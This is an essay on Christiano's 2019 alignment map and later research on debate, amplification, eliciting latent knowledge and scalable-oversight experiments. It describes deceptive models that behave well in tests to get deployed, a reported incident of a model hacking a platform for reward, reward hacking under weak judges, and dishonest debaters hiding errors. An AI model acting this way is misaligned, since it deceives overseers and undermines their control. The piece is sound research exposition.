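# Paul Christiano's 2019 talk "Current work in AI alignment" and how its map of the field has aged

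## What Christiano said in 2019

AI alignment is research on how to build AI systems that pursue the goals people want them to pursue. This is difficult because developers train a neural network on data or rewards until it performs well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Good performance in training does not establish which goals the finished system will pursue.

In the summer of 2019, Paul Christiano gave a talk called "Current work in AI alignment" at EA Global San Francisco, an effective altruism conference. He had recently graduated from the theory group at UC Berkeley and worked on the safety team at OpenAI. According to *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019), he was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and a board member of Ought, an organisation that studied whether people can answer hard questions by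 splitting them into easier ones.

The talk centred on one slide, a tree that divides "make AI go well" into smaller and smaller problems. Christiano posted the slide on the forum LessWrong on 13 October 2019, in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), and explained that he spent most of his time on the highlighted boxes. The transcript, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), is dated 3 April 2020. That month Rohin Shah, a Berkeley PhD student who wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, went through the talk level by level and noted which branch Christiano worked on. The right-hand column below follows Shah's account.

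| Goal | Ways to reach it | Christiano's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI go well | Make AI competent; make AI aligned; cope with its impacts | Make AI aligned |
| Make AI aligned | Pay the alignment tax; reduce it | Reduce it |
| Reduce the tax | Advance alignable algorithms; make existing algorithms alignable | Make existing algorithms alignable |
| Make existing algorithms alignable | Planning; deduction; learning | Learning |
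| Align learning | Outer alignment; inner alignment | Mainly outer alignment |
| Outer alignment | Learn from a teacher; go beyond the teacher | Go beyond the teacher |
| Learn from a teacher | Imitation; feedback; inferred preferences | |
| Go beyond the teacher | Extrapolate; infer robust preferences; build a better teacher | Build a better teacher, by amplification |
| Inner alignment | Adversarial training; transparency; verification | Some writing |

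### Trying to do what the operator wants

The top level of Christiano's map separates an AI's motives, its competence, and its effects on society. The last branch, coping with impacts, covers harm that AI can cause even when no system intends any. Shah's talk from the same period, *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, gave the examples of better weapons in the hands of rival states and change so fast that society locks in bad values. Christiano put most work on reliability under competence, and even the problem of understanding people well.

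Christiano used a narrow definition of alignment, which he called intent alignment. An AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, even if it fails. In his example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes its employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, and knowing more about the employer would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. A well-meaning AI might also make more serious mistakes, such as overlooking a harmful side effect or trying to build an aligned successor and failing.

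In the talk, Christiano called intent alignment perhaps "the minimal thing you want out of your AI". Shah explained the reasoning for this modest goal in *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (2019), a newsletter issue on the slide. A powerful system with the right motives will hopefully check with people before it does anything unusual and irreversible, so gaps in its abilities matter less. Bad motives do more harm as ability grows. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described a world in which AI wants paperclips and people want to flourish. The future is then some compromise between the two, and it may be nearly all paperclips if the AI systems are far more competent than people.

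Christiano admitted that the definition was imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a neural network, and "what the operator wants" is even harder to define. He expected the concept to become more precise only with progress on the problem.

### The alignment tax

Almost nobody wants an AI that works against its owner, but Christiano said people might build one anyway because of the cost of alignment. He called this cost the alignment tax and defined it as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* quotes these words from the talk as the term's first recorded use. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. The cost need not be money. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* also counts developer time, extra computing power and lost performance.

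In an example with invented numbers, a company needs 100 units of computing power to train an unaligned system and 110 to train an aligned one that performs equally well. The tax is (110 − 100) / 100, or 10%. If the company has only 100 units, the tax takes the form of a weaker product instead.

If the alignment tax is zero, an aligned system takes no more time or computing power to develop than an unaligned one and is just as useful, so no developer has a reason to leave alignment out. *What is an alignment tax?* describes the opposite extreme, in which an aligned system would take forever to develop, need infinite computing power or be useless, leaving only a choice between unaligned AI and no AI. The actual tax is presumably somewhere in between.

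Christiano saw two ways to deal with a tax in that middle range. One is to get developers to pay it through persuasion and policy, either by convincing the important ones that alignment is worth the 10 extra units or by arranging agreements so that a developer who pays does not simply lose to one who doesn't. Shah's example of a step toward this was the OpenAI Charter, the company's public statement of principles. The other way is to reduce the tax, which is what Christiano worked on. If researchers find a method that lowers the cost of the aligned system from 110 to 102, the tax falls to 2%, and developers need much less persuading.

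Policy therefore appears on the tree under both paying the tax and coping with impacts, and Shah pointed out that the same effort can serve both. Concern over whether to publish GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, led researchers to build detectors for machine-written text and to coordinate on when to withhold a model.

### Which algorithms to align

An alignable algorithm is a method of building AI whose aligned version has few disadvantages compared with an unaligned one. One way to reduce the alignment tax is to find such methods and make them more powerful. For instance, someone might believe that a system that acts on readable beliefs about the world is easier to align than an opaque network shaped by brute optimisation. They would then try to help the readable kind catch up. Christiano said that this view was not rare among academics, and that it described the outlook of the Machine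 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley.

Christiano's approach was to start from algorithms that already work. He wanted to take a broad class, such as deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error on rewards, and find a general method for turning any algorithm in that class into an aligned version. When somebody improved the ordinary algorithm, the same method would then produce an improved aligned version. Without such a method, alignment researchers would have to start again after every advance, and the alignment tax would keep coming back.

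The next level of the tree divides the problem by type of algorithm. A planning algorithm goes wrong if it ranks plans by a standard that differs from what people want. Christiano suggested that deduction can also go wrong, perhaps more subtly, but he did not elaborate and concentrated on learning. Shah observed that the tree first distinguishes between kinds of AI at this level, and doubted that the levels above would fit equally well if the danger came from, say, very powerful deductive systems.

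### Outer and inner alignment

A learning system can end up with the wrong aim by two separate routes. The developers may have trained it on an objective that rewards the wrong thing. Choosing an objective that rewards what people actually want is outer alignment. Or the objective was fine and the system learned to aim at something else that happened to score well in training. Inner alignment, as Christiano used the term, means making sure that the trained system robustly pursues the training objective. (Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, later gave this broad property the name objective robustness.)

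Shah gave a simple example of an inner failure. A training process searches for a program that wins at tic-tac-toe and finds one that looks ahead for ways to get three in a row. The program plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, but in Connect Four, where a player needs four in a row, it may keep making threes and lose badly. The training results would not have revealed this, because in tic-tac-toe winning and getting three in a row are the same thing. Christiano had made a similar point about people. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet few humans try to have as many children as they can, so one cannot infer a system's motive from the objective that shaped it.

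The slide lists three remedies under inner alignment. In adversarial training, a second AI, or a team of people and AI, looks for situations in which the system would misbehave, for example by deceiving its user, and the developers then train the system against those cases. Its weakness is that it corrects only the failures the adversary finds. Transparency means seeing what goes on inside the network, which also shows the adversary where to look. Verification would be a formal proof that the system will reliably pursue its objective, but Shah was unsure whether anyone could produce one.

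In outer alignment, the easier case is learning from a teacher who understands the task well enough to demonstrate or judge it. The AI can imitate the teacher, try things and learn from the teacher's feedback, or infer the teacher's preferences from their behaviour and pursue those. Imitation tends to need the most examples, which matters when the teacher's time is expensive.

All three are limited by the teacher's abilities. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked crazy to human experts but proved crucial. AlphaGo could find it because the rules of Go determine who wins, so nobody had to approve the individual move. Most tasks have no such rule. Shah imagined an AI that must write an original novel and has a library to learn from. It combines passages from five books into something that reads very nicely. A human judge would have to search thousands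 of books to notice the plagiarism, and so rewards it.

Christiano regarded going beyond the teacher as the hard part of outer alignment. A system might extrapolate from tasks that people understand to tasks that they don't. It might instead infer people's robust preferences, meaning what they really want as opposed to what they say or do. This is hard because people make mistakes. A chess player who loses her queen may have blundered or may be letting a child win, and the AI can't tell which from her moves alone. It needs a theory of how people make mistakes before it can learn what they value. Christiano worked on a third approach, which was to build a better teacher.

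### Amplification and debate

Iterated amplification starts from the thought that a person with helpers can answer harder questions than a person alone. It then makes the helpers out of AI:

1. Train a first AI, A0, on the answers of an unaided person.
2. Give the person a harder question and three copies of A0. Say the question is whether a town should build a bridge at a certain spot. The person splits it into three subquestions (what the bridge would cost, how many people would use it, whether the ground would hold), hands one to each copy, and combines the answers. The person and the copies together are the stronger teacher.
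3. Train a new AI, A1, to give in one go the answers that this team reaches slowly. Researchers call this step distillation. A1 can learn by copying the team's answers or by producing answers that the team approves of.
4. Replace the copies of A0 with copies of A1, and repeat.

Each round adds a level to the tree of questions behind an answer. With three subquestions per question, the first team relies on 3 answers at the bottom. In the second round, each copy of A1 stands in for a team with three helpers, which makes 9. The third round makes 27 and the fourth 81. The fourth team's answer therefore represents 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions across all levels, though the person in that team still reads only three answers. After ten rounds, there would be 59,049 questions at the bottom. Shah described the hope behind such methods as an AI that takes minutes to give the answer a person would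 reach after a thousand years of thought.

The scheme assumes that hard questions break down into easier ones, all the way to questions that an unaided person can answer. This is not obviously true, since an experienced doctor may see at a glance that a patient is ill but be unable to split that judgement into parts. The scheme also assumes that the person combining the answers can catch errors, because ordinary mistakes can add up. If each of the 121 answers were right 99% of the time, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 30%.

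Training must also preserve alignment at each round. A1 has to be trying to help as sincerely as the team that taught it, because copies of A1 make up most of the next teacher, and a bad motive that enters in round two will be present in the teacher from round three onwards. Amplification is a proposal for outer alignment, but it needs inner alignment to succeed every time somebody trains a new model.

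Debate, the other method for building a better teacher, trains AIs to argue against each other before a human judge and rewards the one whose case the judge accepts. It also depends on two assumptions. Judging a debate has to be easier than taking part in one, so that people can assess arguments they could never have come up with themselves. Lying has to be harder than exposing a lie, or training will reward the better liar. Debate might help with the plagiarised novel, because a judge cannot read the whole library, but an opponent who has found the stolen passages need only show one of them next to its source. Debate can also take much less work than going through a full tree of questions, since the two sides can follow only the branch they disagree about, which is four steps in the example above.

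### What Christiano hoped for

Christiano was more hopeful than most people who worked on the problem. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview of 13 August 2019, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation. He called the figure made up, and said it would be between 10% and 50% if powerful AI came soon. The estimate covers only the case where people try to build an AI that does what they want but get one that isn't even trying to; it excludes other dangers from AI. He still thought 10% was a lot. Good preparation might halve the loss, and if one additional researcher contributed a thousandth of that 5-point gain, they would add one 20,000th of the value of the future, which he considered worthwhile.

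His optimism came from counting what he called saving throws, a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. There may be no serious problem; he put the odds that there is one at about two to one. If there is one, people may cope with it as it comes up. They may solve it on paper beforehand, and AI Impacts reports that he gave this at least a one-in-three chance. They may see the danger and decide not to build the AI. Even unaligned AI might turn out to be not that bad. Christiano thought partial success on several of these could add up to a good outcome, but he granted that the failures are correlated, since a society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to fail at coordinating around it.

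He also generally expected problems that make sense on paper to turn out either fairly easy or provably impossible. Few clean problems in algorithms remain unresolved after ten years of serious work, though factoring large numbers is one that does. His expectation is less reassuring for alignment, because he also said that messier problems are more likely to take a great deal of effort, and a problem defined in terms of "trying" and "wants" is not clean.

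The researchers at MIRI disagreed with much of this. They thought his proposals for outer alignment only hid the core difficulty, but Christiano was not yet convinced that there was one. They were pessimistic about using verification, interpretability and adversarial training to solve inner alignment, while he was optimistic. He also found the comparison with evolution less discouraging, and said that if people tried, they could probably breed animals somewhat smarter than humans that were also friendly and docile. According to Bergal, MIRI aimed at a narrow aligned AI that would not destroy the world, while Christiano wanted aligned AI that could compete with unaligned AI, which meant a low tax. He was fairly hopeful about amplification and expected its subproblems to matter even if the method failed.

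Christiano told AI Impacts what evidence would change his views. He wanted to see how models generalise beyond their training, and whether they learn things that simple overseers don't know and use that knowledge to produce bad outcomes that look good. Above all, he would watch for the first AI that behaves well to win people's trust while intending to betray them later. If that happened "despite modest effort to prevent it", he would have to accept that the worry was real.

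## Theory and argument since the talk

### Where the tree divides the problem

In a comment under Christiano's post of the slide, Shah noted that the alignment tax appears only on the alignment branch, and not under competence or coping with impacts, though both also take effort. He thought the slide omitted it under impacts for lack of space, since he expected that branch to need extra work too. He broadly agreed with leaving it off competence, since he hoped that a well-motivated AI would check with people before taking drastic steps. He thought work on motives was the technical work that adds most to long-term safety, but that reliability still matters for the motives themselves, which might need verification, transparency and adversarial training.

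A weakness of this argument is that an AI needs competence to recognise which steps are irreversible. An assistant that means to check before such steps will still delete the only copy of a database without asking if it believes there is a backup.

In 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES) that solving alignment in Christiano's sense, between one AI and one operator, would not be enough. They treated it as a special case of a broader problem, in which any number of people delegate tasks to any number of AI systems. For example, two rival trading firms could each own an AI that does exactly what its firm wants, and the two systems could still react to each other so fast that they crash a market neither firm meant to harm.

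Shah granted the point but defended the narrower focus. He argued that aligning one AI with one person is a well-defined technical problem that researchers can work on in advance without guessing what governments will do. A solution would also help with the larger problem, because people who want an AI to treat many parties fairly need some way to make it aim at fairness. He thought governments, courts and antitrust law could handle the rest better than technical researchers, and expected Critch to disagree most with that. All of this fits on the tree under coping with impacts, but the objection suggests that this category, which the tree does not subdivide, is very large. Shah's answer also depends on institutions keeping up with AI.

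Hubinger's correction concerned the boxes under learning. Suppose developers train an agent to run mazes by rewarding it for reaching the end, and every training maze happens to have a red arrow there. In new mazes the arrow is somewhere else, and the agent runs to the arrow. It is still good at mazes, but it no longer pursues the training objective. Christiano would have called this a failure of inner alignment. Hubinger called it a failure of objective robustness, and kept "inner alignment" for agents that are themselves optimisers. An agent that searches through possible paths and picks one that leads to the arrow is an optimiser whose goal differs from the one it was trained on, while an agent that only turns toward red by reflex is not an optimiser. The distinction affects the remedy, because more varied mazes would probably expose the reflex, whereas a capable planner might work out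 that it was in training and run to the end of the maze until training stopped.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, also split the alignment tax in two, using the term competitiveness. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI for. He thought amplification would probably be training-competitive for tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Even where it was, it would not be performance-competitive if some problems need flashes of insight that a tree of people answering subquestions cannot reproduce. Expressing the tax as 10% more computing power misses that case, since no amount of computing power would supply the missing ability.

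### Obfuscated arguments

Amplification and debate are both meant to check arguments too long for anyone to read. In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano reported a serious obstacle. They had tested debate with human debaters and judges and closed a series of loopholes. For instance, to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater who had made the statement. But a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false.

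Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors and divides this into two subclaims, that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false but can't tell which, because anyone who could always tell could factor the number. Whichever range the honest debater challenges, the dishonest one splits it in two again. Twenty rounds would divide the full range into about a million pieces, and the claim "no factor here" would be true of all but one or two of them, so a judge who checks a few pieces finds nothing wrong.

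The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because some sound arguments are also long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can claim that such an argument contains an error somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, one side says an error is likely, the other says it is unlikely, and the steps the judge checks hold up.

Barnes and Christiano expected debate to survive the factoring example, because the honest side could probably explain to the judge what was suspicious about it. They worried more that they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, including one about icebergs. The general method for defending a wrong answer is to pick a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argue for it, and repeat. After ten such subclaims, the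 debater has about five false statements to build on, and neither side knows which ones they are.

People can therefore trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for errors, or robust enough that it takes many errors to overturn it. In theory, this greatly reduces the range of problems that debate can settle. The original proof for debate gave the debaters unlimited computing power. A judge with a modest amount could then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and Christiano had extended the result to a still larger class, NEXP, in which the supporting argument may be exponentially long. They concluded that with debaters of realistic ability, the judge can settle only problems in the class MA, which are roughly claims with a proof short enough to check directly.

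They thought many important decisions lack an argument of the required kind. An expert, such as a doctor judging that a patient is ill, can be rightly 90% sure without being able to write down reasons that would make a layperson equally sure. The problem affects amplification as much as debate, because the person at the top of the tree of questions also relies on someone being able to find the faulty branch.

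### Prover-estimator debate

In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen and others published a form of debate that avoids obfuscation, but the debaters have to write out the entire argument in steps a person could judge. This gives up the shortcut that made debate attractive. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the shortcut and changed the rules so that nobody has to find the error:

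1. One AI, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into a few subclaims.
2. A second AI, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the two continue until they reach something a person can judge. If the estimator's number was off in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If it was off in the other direction, the prover pays.

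Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one at random and claims the estimate is too low. It gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average, the prover gains nothing by hiding the error.

The main theorem has two parts. For any dishonest prover, some estimator does well on average with effort "comparable to their dishonest opponent", however obscure the prover's subclaims are. An honest prover can also win, but only if the AI can answer each of its own subclaims correctly and the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most a probability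 ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of the studies did, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument in which all ten steps must hold has a ρ of 10, because with a 10% chance of error in each step, the errors can fall so that one step is always wrong. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate, so more fragile arguments guarantee a smaller reward. With two levels, it is 1/64 for the drug claim and 1/1,000 for the ten-step argument.

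"Comparable" effort also needs qualifying, because the proof's bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only if each claim splits into very few parts.

The 2025 version had an error in its main theorem. Three new co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version of July 2026 defines stability differently. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unchecked post by an outsider, discussed another problem with the 2025 version. That version relied on independent pieces of evidence to make an argument stable, but twenty studies are little better than one if they all use the same faulty data. The corrected definition makes no assumption about how errors are related, but the prover still has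 to find an argument that meets it.

Barnes admired the proof but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscation. She and Christiano had asked how to tell true but fragile arguments from false ones, and the new protocol rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety. In the terms of Christiano's talk, this is an alignment tax, because a developer who trains AI this way gives up some correct answers that a less careful competitor might use.

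A complete solution to obfuscation would still cover only part of the outer alignment box in Christiano's tree. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team took a research agenda from *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a plan for arguing that a system is safe. The plan also requires good human input and guarantees that training explores enough of what the AI could do. Once outer alignment is in place, the plan relies on continued training during use to achieve enough inner alignment, and only in low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is a disaster. Inner alignment therefore depends on outer alignment in this plan, although the tree puts them in separate boxes.

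### From better teachers to explanations

In *AMA* (2021), Christiano explained that he left OpenAI largely to work on conceptual and theoretical questions. He founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge is about how to get an AI to tell people what it knows when they can't check the answer. In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. People would still see a diamond, even though the AI may know it is gone.

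Suppose developers train the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond there?" using 1,000 cases that people have labelled from the camera footage. Training could produce an honest model, which gives its best estimate of whether the diamond is there, or a model that predicts what a person watching the footage would say. If the labels are all correct, both models score 1,000 and training does not favour the honest one. If the footage fooled the people in ten cases, the honest model scores 990 and the other still scores 1,000. Barnes and Christiano had already warned that most ways of training would favour answers that sound plausible to supervisors.

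The problem does not fit neatly into either box under learning. The ten wrong labels make the objective reward the wrong thing, which is a failure of outer alignment. Even with perfect labels and a correct objective, the model may learn the wrong rule, which is a failure of objective robustness. A better teacher gives fewer wrong labels but cannot determine which rule the model learns.

ARC has therefore since looked for the reasons behind a model's answers. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano described research into a new kind of proof system that might explain a model's behaviour. He returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and set out the current plan in *Returning to ARC*. Researchers would find a mechanistic explanation (one based on internal computations) of why a network does well in training. They would use it to predict how the network will behave in new situations, and use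 those predictions to create a better training objective. For instance, an explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained.

The plan depends on two assumptions. The first, which Christiano thinks is very likely true, is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. Most mathematicians and physicists believe this in some form, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls it the no-coincidence principle. Neural networks are a hard test of it, because anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random maths problems, but nobody can predict that rate from its inner workings. The second assumption, which Christiano thinks is less than 50% likely to be true, is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, so an automatic search like the one that trains networks could also explain them.

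ARC has also made the idea more precise by conjecturing that, as researchers use more computing power, mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best estimates from experiment. The baseline is simple sampling, which needs four times as many runs to halve its typical error. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

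On the 2019 tree, this is a move from building a better teacher toward transparency. The plan as he describes it does not use amplification.

### Leaving the problem to AI

*Returning to ARC* also contains a new map of the field. Christiano sorts most research, apart from ambitious work on explaining networks, into shaping how models generalise, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. He guesses there is a 20-30% chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman.

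The failure Christiano describes starts with ordinary training. Developers penalise bad behaviour, and the model learns to seek reward while avoiding penalties. A powerful enough model can do this by stopping people from noticing what it has done or from taking back control. An AI with ambitious goals of its own might look better still, because it would behave well in every test to get deployed. Neither kind of AI shows its motives in its behaviour, so developers may be unable to train those motives out. Christiano concludes that modern systems "are not aligned with human intent". Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) took a milder view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" and worried mainly about future ones. He wrote before the summer of 2026, when a model tried to hack into the AI platform Hugging Face for reward.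 Christiano cites that incident as a small version of what he fears.

Patel (2026), introducing a November interview in *Paul Christiano*, reported Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This is compatible with the more hopeful figure of 20-30%, since several weak methods may do better together. In a made-up example, three methods that each have a 40% chance of working would all fail about 22% of the time if they were independent, but 60% of the time if they always failed together. Christiano stresses that methods of the same type are highly correlated.

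According to Patel, the hope is that AIs will find the solution during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. The tree has no box for this. Amplification comes closest, but its AI helpers strengthen a teacher within a method that people have already designed. In 2019 the hope would have fallen under one of Christiano's saving throws, that people may cope with the problem as it comes up. Joe Carlsmith's later map includes it explicitly. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) places his technical proposals within a larger plan that relies on automated alignment research. He also treats control over an AI's options separately from control over its motives. The tree has no obvious place for control over options either, because monitoring an AI so that a takeover attempt fails doesn't require the AI to be aligned.

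Christiano's tree also leaves out research on model organisms, which is a way to test the approaches the tree lists for solving the problem. Researchers deliberately create misalignment in real models to study it and try out remedies. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* compares this to biologists' use of fruit flies.

Christiano is wary of relying on AI to do the research. He expects buying time would yield months or years rather than decades, much of it chaotic. He also thinks AI systems' conceptual work may remain "slop" that only looks good in the short term. The vault example shows why that would be hard to fix. If people can't tell a sound alignment proposal from a merely plausible one, training on their judgements will reward the plausible one. Help from AI is safest where people can check the results, such as a proof or a measured prediction, and ARC is trying to turn more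 of the alignment problem into work they can check.

Researchers still disagree about how much difficulty remains. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records a debate that August in which Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Irving's own theorem cannot settle the dispute, because it proves that a protocol works if arguments are stable and the AI knows the answers to its subclaims, but only experiments can show how often those conditions hold. Irving considered the follow-up experiments on oversight too weak to detect obfuscation.

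## Controlled experiments on the methods in the map

Most experiments on Christiano's methods test whether a weak supervisor does better with a method than without it, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. This is a simpler question than whether anyone can catch an obfuscated argument. Researchers usually study it with questions whose answers they already know, so that they can mark the supervisor's work.

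### Amplification

In 2021, an OpenAI team that Christiano and Jan Leike managed tried part of amplification on summarising whole novels, a task that takes people a long time to check. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), the team cut each book into passages by a fixed rule. A version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. If each round shortens the text eightfold, a 100,000-word novel shrinks to 12,500 words, then about 1,600, then about 200.

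People trained the model at every level, first by writing sample summaries and then by choosing the better of two that the model had written. At the upper levels, they compared a summary only with the shorter summaries it was based on, so they never had to read the book. Without this shortcut, each training example would have cost over 50 times as much.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but its summaries were on average much worse than the human ones.

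Summaries of whole books were rated lower than those from any single step because errors built up from level to level. Splitting the task itself caused some of these errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. The team also skipped distillation, which would have meant training a model to go straight from book to summary. The experiment therefore tests whether people can supervise a task in pieces, but provides little evidence about whether a model's motives would persist through repeated rounds of training.

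Summarising is easy to split because every piece is the same kind of work. Ought (2020) had already tried splitting a harder task, judging arguments, with people in all the roles. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Judges then saw only one step of the argument and estimated whether it held. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

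Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and the best settings, the method was right about 34 of 49 claims, or 69%. It accepted one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and with different settings, accuracy fell to 55%. Judges disagreed so much about individual steps that Ought called the method "brittle". One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the words "kids" and "brats" for the activists. The full review made clear that they were adults, but no short quotation could show this.

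Ought later replaced the people with language models. In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), a developer broke questions about scientific papers into steps, found the step that failed, and fixed it or split it further. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a medical trial, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language research papers. The developer had the right answers throughout, which someone overseeing a superhuman AI would not have. The paper also cites a finding that models got about 40% of questions wrong even when they had answered every subquestion correctly.

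They expected that, without better tools, training on results alone would eventually "crush" this approach on performance. In Christiano's terms, they predicted that the approach's alignment tax would grow. The newer experiments on building a better teacher mostly test debate.

### Debate

Early tests with human debaters found that short debates did not help judges answer hard reading questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the first strong result with AI debaters. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which had the story, argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. For comparison, judges heard from a single AI consultant, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

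| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then made the AIs more persuasive by picking the best of several draft arguments. Judges became more accurate with debates and less accurate with consultants. The debate result is encouraging, because training an AI to win debates also makes it more persuasive. But the debaters' only advantage over the judge was having the story. Without the quotation checker, a dishonest debater could have made up a different story.

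*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that the benefit of debate depended on whether the judge had the same information as the debaters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and models of equal or lower ability judged, across nine tasks. In some of these, including maths, coding and logic problems, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it clearly beat the judge's unaided answer only when the judge lacked the source article, and even then not for the weakest judge. When both sides had the same information, debate slightly improved GPT-3.5's performance as a judge, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro's, and made that of the small model Gemma 7B worse.

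Debate did have one advantage for training. When a consultant could choose which answer to defend, judges believed it about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. A debater defending the wrong answer against an opponent was much less likely to convince them. Training an AI on the judges' verdicts from consultancy would therefore reward its mistakes.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps. A strong model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged it. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings, including Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6, and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge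 at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. The evidence is limited because there were only five pairings and the successful ones also had the most capable models.

Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique worked as well as a debate with rebuttals, and the 2024 Google study also found no benefit from extra rounds. In theory, much of debate's power comes from following a disagreement deeper over many rounds. If one critique is enough, the questions were probably too shallow to test that theory.

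All these studies only prompted models to debate, but the original proposal was to train them by debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested such training on competition-style maths problems. One model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker model judged without seeing the correct answers. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

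Without a critic, the solver soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, which researchers call reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy stayed high for much longer. It peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines. With an even weaker judge, reward hacking began sooner without a critic, but an extra round in which the solver responded to its critic compensated for the weaker judge.

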